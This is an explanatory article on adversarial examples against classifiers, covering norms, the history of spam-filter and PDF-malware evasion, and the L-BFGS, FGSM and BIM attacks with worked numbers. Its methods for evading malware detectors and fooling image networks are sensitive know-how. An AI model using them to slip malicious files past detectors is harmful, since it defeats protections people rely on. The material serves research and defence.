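# Adversarial examples in neural networks: their discovery, the standard attacks, and exact solution by mixed-integer programming

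## Classifiers, perturbations and the attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a trained neural network assigns it to the wrong class. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives two reasons why the phenomenon matters. Attackers might exploit it, and it shows that networks are not robust, meaning that their performance gets much worse when the data changes slightly.

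Constructing an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Fast methods for solving it can miss the best solution, but exact methods that are guaranteed to find it are slow. Much of the research concerns how far their results differ.

### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A greyscale image has one value per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The handwritten digits in MNIST, the simplest of the standard test sets, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. Photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, usually enter a network as more than 100,000 numbers.

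The function outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities. If a picture of a cat receives logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the input.

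A network computes logits from pixels through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and usually applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice in this literature is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear steps is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and every logit is a linear function of the pixels within each region.

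Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the cat it is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42, and it would rise to 2.30 if the probability fell to 0.10. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, or how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

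Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Applying the chain rule back to the input gives the input gradient, whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The attacker uses this gradient to choose each step, which takes about as much computation as a training step, one forward and one backward pass through the network.

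### Measuring a perturbation

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original image x, giving the new input x + δ. Every pixel of x + δ must still lie between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. The size of δ is called its distortion, and researchers nearly always measure it with an Lp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, and L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change. L0 counts the changed pixels. It is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count.

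One perturbation of a 784-pixel image brightens one pixel by 0.3 and darkens another by 0.4. The table compares it with two others on the same image.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels change, by +0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives the smallest distortion of the three under L∞ and by far the largest under each of the other norms. "The nearest adversarial example" is therefore defined only for a given norm, and results under different norms cannot be compared.

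None of these norms captures human perception. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can still produce a large distortion under all four. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly and use L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work did. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, argue that the norms are an adequate simplification when the permitted distortion is small enough. Keeping the perturbation small ensures that the correct label has not changed, so the network's new answer is an error. The size limit matters less for modelling real attackers. Serban and colleagues point out that a machine cannot tell a small perturbation from a large one, and an attacker with no human observer to deceive has little reason to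 stay close to the original.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

One form of the problem asks for the nearest adversarial example:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the network misclassifies x + δ, and x + δ lies in [0, 1]ⁿ,

where n is the number of pixel values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed it this way, under L2 and with a chosen wrong label, for the first attack on deep networks. The smallest achievable value is the minimum distortion of x. It is zero for an input that the network already gets wrong.

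The other form fixes a budget ε and asks for the most damage within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ lies in [0, 1]ⁿ,

where y is the correct label. This is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use. A common budget for colour images is ε = 8/255 under L∞. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so no colour value may move by more than eight steps. Since distortion below the limit costs the attacker nothing, attacks of this kind tend to spend the whole budget, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat the two forms as opposite ends of a trade-off between a small perturbation and a confident error.

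An attack that maximises the loss can end at an image the network classifies correctly, even when a lower-loss image within the budget would fool it. With ten classes, the correct class can win with a probability barely above 0.10, at a loss near 2.30, or lose with a probability of 0.49, at a loss of only 0.71. The margin avoids this problem because its sign shows whether the image is misclassified, and several attacks use a difference of logits as their objective for this or a related reason. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, drop the loss and ask whether any permitted image gives the correct class a lower logit than some other class.

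A binary search over ε finds the minimum distortion by repeatedly testing whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget. This works because an adversarial example within one budget is also within every larger one, so the minimum distortion is the smallest budget that suffices. The search starts with an interval from 0 to the distance of any known adversarial example and tests the midpoint. A success moves the upper end down to the distance of the new example, and a failure moves the lower end up to the midpoint, so each test at least halves the interval. Starting from a width of 0.2, eight tests bring it below 0.001, the precision at which Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) stopped in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Their test gave a proved answer at each budget. If a test can miss adversarial examples, only the upper end of the interval is reliable, because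 a failure doesn't prove that the budget is too small. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which *HO-FMN* (2024) describes, adjusts the budget during the attack. It reduces ε while the current image fools the network, and moves the image towards the wrong class between adjustments.

Robust accuracy at budget ε, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every permitted perturbation, equals the share whose minimum distortion exceeds ε. The minimum distortions of the test inputs therefore give robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget test gives it at only one.

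Either form can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for a wrong label chosen in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen one. The minimum distortion for an untargeted attack is the smallest of the minimums for each target class, so an attacker can also solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner consider this slower but often more accurate than a direct untargeted search. On ImageNet, where it would take 999 runs per image, they sampled 100 target classes instead.

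Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker can read the architecture and every weight, and so can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or develop an attack on a substitute network and hope it works on the target. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers, because a defence that relies on secret weights fails once the weights leak or someone trains a good enough substitute.

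### The linear case, which has a formula

For a linear classifier, we can find the nearest adversarial example without a search. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, by multiplying each pixel value by its weight, summing the products and adding a constant b. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface called the decision boundary.

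To reach it, a perturbation must cancel the score: w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of w·δ is never more than ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂. Hence ‖δ‖₂ must be at least

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

and a perturbation pointing straight along w attains that bound, namely δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂². Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, build an attack on deep networks out of this formula.

With weights w = (3, −4) and b = −0.2, a two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.3) has a score of 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The length of w is 5, so the boundary is 1.0/5 = 0.2 away. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.12, 0.16), which moves the image to (0.68, 0.46), where the score is zero. Any further step in the same direction, however small, flips the label.

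Other norms change only the denominator. Under L∞ it becomes ‖w‖₁ = 7, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves both pixels by 1/7, about 0.14. Under L1 it becomes the largest absolute weight, 4, and the smallest perturbation changes only the second pixel, by 0.25. For a fixed L∞ budget ε, the best attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. The label flips once that shift exceeds |f(x)|, which happens when ε exceeds the same 1/7.

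With more than two classes, a linear model has a flat boundary between the predicted class and each other class. The L2 distance from the input to each boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The minimum L2 distortion is the smallest of these distances. The class with the second-highest logit need not have the nearest boundary, because a class with a lower logit may have weights that differ more from those of the predicted class, which shortens the distance. All these formulas omit the constraint that pixels stay between 0 and 1. When the nearest boundary point falls outside that range, the true minimum is larger, but standard methods still find it reliably.

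### Local optima, and two responses to them

A deep network has no such formula because its decision boundary is not flat. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the same ReLUs stay on, so the linear formula holds there, but the point it gives may lie outside the region, where different weights apply. A network with 70 ReLUs has up to 2⁷⁰ on/off combinations, more than 10²¹. The input gradient gives an attacker only the slope in the current region.

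The difficulty shows up with a single pixel. Suppose its original value is 0.50 and the margin at a new value v is

1.04 − 4·ReLU(v − 0.48) − 13·ReLU(0.48 − v).

At a pixel value of 0.50 the margin is 0.96, and it falls as the pixel brightens. An attack that follows the gradient in small steps therefore brightens the pixel, crosses the boundary at 0.74 and returns an adversarial example at distance 0.24. The nearest adversarial example is only 0.10 away, at 0.40, but reaching it requires darkening the pixel. If the change is limited to 0.20, the attack stops at 0.70, where the margin is still 0.16, and finds no adversarial example, even though darkening the pixel to 0.30 would have given a margin of −1.30.

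The stopping point at 0.70 is a local optimum, meaning that no small permitted move from it improves the result. The value 0.30 is the global optimum, the best in the whole permitted range. In a convex minimisation problem, where the objective and permitted region have no separate valleys, every local optimum is also global, so following the slope will not get stuck at a worse solution. The loss of a deep network as a function of its input offers no such guarantee. Carlini and colleagues observed the toy example's failure in a real but small digit classifier, where gradient descent sometimes started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues found many scattered local maxima in the loss, but of similar height, which suggests that an attacker who misses the global maximum will often still find one nearly as high. They acknowledge that repeated searches cannot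 rule out an isolated, much higher peak.

Researchers have dealt with this difficulty in two ways. One is to use a heuristic attack, which is fast but may stop at a local optimum. When the attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the misclassification by running the network on the image, and the size of the perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy measured with a heuristic attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

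Marro and Lombardi define an exact attack as one that solves the minimum-distortion problem to optimality or, for a fixed budget, succeeds if and only if a solution exists. If it finds nothing within the budget, that result is a certificate, or proof, that no adversarial example exists within that distance of the input. Such an attack can be built with mixed-integer linear programming, which represents whether each ReLU is on or off with a variable restricted to 0 or 1. Exact attacks can require a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows.

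## How adversarial examples were discovered

Spammers were fooling classifiers years before anyone fooled a deep network. Early spam filters learned which words are common in junk mail and which are common in ordinary mail. Spammers responded by inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Researchers began to study this formally in 2004 and called the spammers' tactic evasion, which means altering a malicious input so that a trained classifier accepts it. In 2013, researchers at Google, Facebook and two universities found that imperceptible changes to images could make neural networks misclassify them.

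### Evading spam filters

Many of the filters were linear, so each word had a weight and a message with a positive total counted as spam. Biggio (2025) gives an example in the lecture *Wild Patterns*. The word "start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so a message with all five scores +6. The spammer misspells "start" and "bang" so that the filter no longer counts them, which lowers the score to 3. Adding the word "campus", which has a weight of −4, lowers it to −1, and the message gets through.

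Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, looked for the cheapest set of changes that would work. They attacked a naive Bayes filter, which adds up separate evidence from each word and flags a message whose total exceeds a threshold. Let "gap" be the amount by which a spam message exceeds the threshold, and let uᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 otherwise. Apart from a rule against changing the same feature twice, the spammer's problem is:

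minimise Σ costᵢ uᵢ, subject to: Σ gainᵢ uᵢ ≥ gap, and every uᵢ is 0 or 1,

where gainᵢ is the amount by which change i lowers the total. This is an integer linear program, and its solution is the nearest message that the filter accepts. The problem is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues rounded the gains to a grid and solved it to any precision they wanted by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller versions of the same problem. The first formal attack on a classifier was therefore essentially an exact one.

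Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. It missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody attacked it, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. They also built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best response, and it missed only 93.

Earlier work assumed that the spammer knew every weight in the filter, but Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an attacker who can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They defined the "minimal adversarial cost" as the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts, which is the equivalent of minimum distortion. Their algorithm starts from an accepted message and moves it towards the spam that the attacker wants to send by undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. They proved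 that if every change has the same cost, the final cost is at most twice the minimum.

In practice, the attack came closer to the minimum than that. Lowd and Meek attacked filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and computed the minimum from the weights for comparison. Over half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. These figures omit the runs in which the attacker could not get started, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes.

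### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

The weights of a linear classifier show an attacker which features to change. A classifier with a curved decision boundary has no such weights, and some researchers thought this made it safer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in an earlier survey also called *Wild Patterns*, describe a detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side, and in this case the boundary was curved. The strongest attack its designers could devise succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, compared with half against a linear detector. Biggio's group suspected that the attack failed because it was unsuited to curved boundaries, and that the input gradient would show which features to change.

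Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this idea into a general attack. If g is a score that is positive for malicious inputs, the attacker's problem is:

minimise g(x′), subject to: d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where x′ is the altered version of the input x and d measures the distance between them. This is the fixed-budget form of the problem. Biggio and colleagues preferred it because a defender could stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly, so an attacker should aim for a confident error. Their algorithm repeatedly takes a fixed step against the gradient, and moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it leaves it. It ends when the objective stops falling. They warned that it could end at a local minimum where the input is still classified as malicious.

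Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on PDF files, representing each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM, while SVMs with curved boundaries took more additions to evade. Neural networks with one hidden layer appeared much more robust only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped almost immediately. They then added a term to the objective that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, and the attack succeeded on the networks far more often.

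The attacker didn't need access to the detector's internals. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labeled by the real one, then attacked the substitute. Without the extra term, the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as files from a direct attack.

The same paper also alters an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classifies it as a 7. The total change in brightness was at most 5,000 grey levels, or an L1 distance of 19.6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The altered image looked only slightly like a 7. Biggio and Roli later described this work as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the nonlinear classifiers attacked in the 2013 paper were PDF detectors.

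### Who was first

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on 21 December 2013, after Biggio's group had presented its attack at a conference that year. They cited none of the work on evasion. Biggio calls their finding an independent discovery, and Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, describes the two projects as concurrent.

Biggio's group wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat a security system. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to visualise what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The group expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible.

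Biggio's group was therefore the first to demonstrate gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and attacks through a substitute trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues showed that large image networks were vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations. They also tested whether the same images would fool networks with different architectures, and they introduced the name "adversarial examples". A timeline in Goodfellow (2017) similarly credits Biggio's work with fooling neural networks and Szegedy's with fooling ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly.

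Biggio and Roli complain mainly about later authors who date the whole field from 2014. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still call this a widespread misconception. The two research communities knew little of each other's work. Shalizi (2014), in his November slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, suggested that someone should try to construct adversarial examples for a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done the year before. The organisers of ICLR (2024) made Szegedy's paper runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. That is fair for deep networks, but research on attacking other classifiers was already well established.

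### The L-BFGS attack

Adversarial examples were the second of two findings that Szegedy and colleagues reported. The first was about interpreting a single unit in a network by collecting the images that activate it most, which was common practice. They found that the images collected for random combinations of units looked just as coherent, both on MNIST and on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They concluded that meaning is in a layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual units. Shalizi thought the evidence was weak for either view, because people readily find common themes in random collections.

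The second finding concerned images nearly identical to one that a network classifies correctly. Researchers generally assumed that the network would classify these correctly too. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues defined D(x, l) as the image closest to x in L2 distance that the network assigns a chosen wrong label l. Finding this image is the targeted form of the minimum-distortion problem.

The condition on the label is awkward for a gradient method, because a label changes abruptly and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

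minimise c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l), subject to: x + δ lies in [0, 1]ⁿ.

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The positive number c sets the balance between them. For each value of c, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. They then searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful perturbation.

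An example with two classes and one dark pixel shows how c works. Suppose that brightening the pixel by t lowers the margin from 1 to 1 − 5t, so the boundary is at t = 0.2. The loss for the wrong label is ln(1 + e^(1−5t)), and the attack minimises ct plus this loss. With c = 3 the minimum is at t = 0.12, which is too small to change the label. With c = 1 it is at t = 0.48, which changes the label but is more than twice as large as necessary. With c = 2.4 it is at t = 0.216, and it approaches 0.2 as c rises towards 2.5. The best value is the largest c that still changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which must be a slip, since a smaller c permits a larger perturbation.

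The method gives the right answer on the toy problem because the loss there is convex. Szegedy and colleagues state that their method would find D(x, l) exactly for convex losses, but only approximates it for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. (With more than two classes, convexity is not quite enough, because two images can have the same loss for the chosen label when only one of them is classified as that label.) They therefore knew that the first attack on deep networks was a heuristic, and the distortions they called minimum are only upper bounds on the true minimum.

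### The perturbations it found

Szegedy and colleagues report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They published randomly chosen photographs of various subjects that AlexNet classified correctly before the perturbation and labelled as ostriches after it. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065.

They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. A distortion of 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. They also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that other researchers had trained on unlabelled YouTube images. They added a car classifier to it, and small perturbations made the classifier miss cars it had previously detected.

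The most detailed results come from MNIST. The table gives the average distortion that reduced each classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. For these 784-pixel images, the L2 norm of a distortion is 28 times its root mean square.

| Classifier | Test error | Distortion (root mean square) | Distortion (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
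| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

A linear classifier with light weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with hidden layers, so depth was not the cause. This fits the later theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Heavier weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

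Random noise did much less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the size of the adversarial perturbations. The digits became hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images for either network with two hidden layers. The effect of an adversarial perturbation therefore depends far more on its direction than on its size, and random sampling around an image is very unlikely to find an adversarial direction.

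### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues next tested whether images made to fool one network would fool another. They began with the classifiers in the table, all trained on the same data. The network with 200-unit layers misclassified 6.6% of the images made for the network with 100-unit layers, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the larger one. Images made for the linear classifier with heavy weight decay fooled these two networks most often, with error rates of 47% and 48%, but their perturbations were more than twice as large.

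In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves, then trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same layer sizes, while B's were different. The table gives the error rates on test images, with the size of the noise or perturbation in brackets.

| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
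| Unchanged | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for A, amplified (0.1) | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Without amplification, transfer to C was weak. All of the images made for A fooled A, but C misclassified only about 6% of them, compared with 2.1% when there was no attack. Images made for B caused a 5.1% error rate on C, and images made for C caused an 8.2% error rate on both A and B. Even networks trained on the same half of the data did not reliably share adversarial examples, since images made for B caused only a 6.25% error rate on A.

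When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged each perturbation by about 60%, to a size of 0.1, without changing its direction, C's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This is probably because an attack that minimizes distortion stops just beyond A's decision boundary, and C's boundary is usually a little further away. A and C were sensitive to perturbations in similar directions, although their training sets had no images in common. Biggio and Roli argue that, for the same reason, attacks designed to produce confident errors transfer better than attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. Later black-box attacks exploited this kind of transfer.

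### Bounding how much a network can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of this instability in the network's weights, using Lipschitz constants. A layer has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance s never changes its output by more than Ls. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and then applies a ReLU, L is at most the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

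For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers they were 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000. This calculation therefore does not rule out that a change to the image could produce a change in the logits about 790,000 times as large.

A bound this large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because real perturbations may fall far short of it. To reach it, the change leaving each layer would have to point in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs would have to let all of it through. A small enough bound would guarantee that no perturbation of a given size can change the label, because the logits could not move far enough to reverse their order.

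For AlexNet, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the L2 change in the logit vector, so for an image with a margin of 10, the bound rules out adversarial examples only within an L2 distance of 10 / (√2 × 790,000), or about 0.000009. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had L2 norms of roughly 2 or more, over 200,000 times as large, and the bound does not establish whether adversarial examples exist at distances in between.

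Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training to make the network more stable. They acknowledged that their analysis did not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Shalizi found the analysis unpersuasive even for a single network, because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, while an adversarial example depends on how the network behaves near one image.

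### Training on adversarial examples, and a conjecture

An obvious remedy for a network's failures on adversarial examples is to train it on them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones made against the current network, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. The test error fell below 1.2%. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

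The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the input image, and perturbing the higher layers seemed the most useful. They measured the error on ordinary test images, not on new adversarial examples, so the experiment did not show that the network had become harder to attack. Shalizi similarly objected that the training might just have moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. Later researchers developed the idea into adversarial training, formulated as a contest between an attacker who maximises the loss and a trainer who minimises it. Although this experiment improved accuracy on ordinary images, the US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed data, and that making models resist evasion without losing accuracy is still an open problem.

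Szegedy and colleagues ended with the puzzle of why a network that performs well on new images would fail on images that look the same. They conjectured that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that almost every test image has one nearby. The rational numbers are dense because there is one between any two numbers, but the probability that a number drawn at random from an interval is rational is zero. Szegedy and colleagues added that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Shalizi and his audience agreed that errors on such a set would not affect average accuracy, but he doubted that anyone could prove the set exists.

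The comparison with the rational numbers does not hold literally for ordinary networks. Their logits are continuous functions of the pixels, so the network correctly labels every image in some small region around an image with a positive margin, and adversarial examples cannot be arbitrarily close to that image. Similarly, an adversarial example with a negative margin is surrounded by others, so adversarial examples occupy regions with volume, unlike the rational numbers. The noise experiments are consistent with a looser version of the conjecture, in which these regions are close to most images but occupy too little of the space around them for random noise to land in them.

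## Gradient-step attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD)

The L-BFGS attack is slow because it computes many gradients for each value of c that it tries. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that led them to an attack that computes only one gradient. Other researchers made this attack stronger by taking several smaller steps, and then trained networks to resist the stronger attack.

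### How small changes add up

For a linear model with weights w, the best attack within an L∞ budget of ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if the input has n values and the mean absolute weight is m. The budget limits each pixel separately, so an image with more pixels allows a larger shift at the same L∞ distortion.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of one brightness step, 1/255, the shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class model, this can multiply the odds against the correct class by e^5.9, or about 365, which is enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 in its favour into more than 3 to 1 against it. On a 784-pixel digit, the same budget and mean weight give a shift of only 0.03.

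Random noise has a much smaller effect because most of the changes cancel. If every value in the photograph moves up or down by one step at random, and all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.015. This is nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues found earlier, that noise does little damage.

The shift grows in proportion to n only if the mean weight m stays the same. Models with more inputs often have smaller weights, and if m shrinks as 1/√n, the shift grows only as √n.

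### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but its loss is approximately linear close to any given image. If g is the input gradient at x, then

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g·δ.

The attacker wants to make g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Each term depends on only one pixel, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately by setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

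x_adv = x + ε·sign(g).

For a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.062 under the linear approximation. The second pixel moves as far as the first, even though it affects the loss much less, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately. With an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

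FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, because the loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

They also tested FGSM on classifiers for all ten digits, with the same budget of 0.25. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white.

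In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, roughly one brightness step, left the photograph looking identical, but the network then labelled it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

### Taking several steps

FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, mainly wanted to know whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. For this study they introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which recomputes the gradient after each small step:

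x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the input gradient at xₜ and α is the step size. The clip function moves any pixel that has gone too far back to within ε of its original value, and keeps it within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1/255. With ε measured in brightness steps, they took ε + 4 or 1.25ε iterations, whichever was smaller, which gives 10 iterations for a budget of 8/255.

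They compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget to 32/255 reduced it little further. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at budgets below 48/255. Because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, they also tried a targeted version of BIM, which lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

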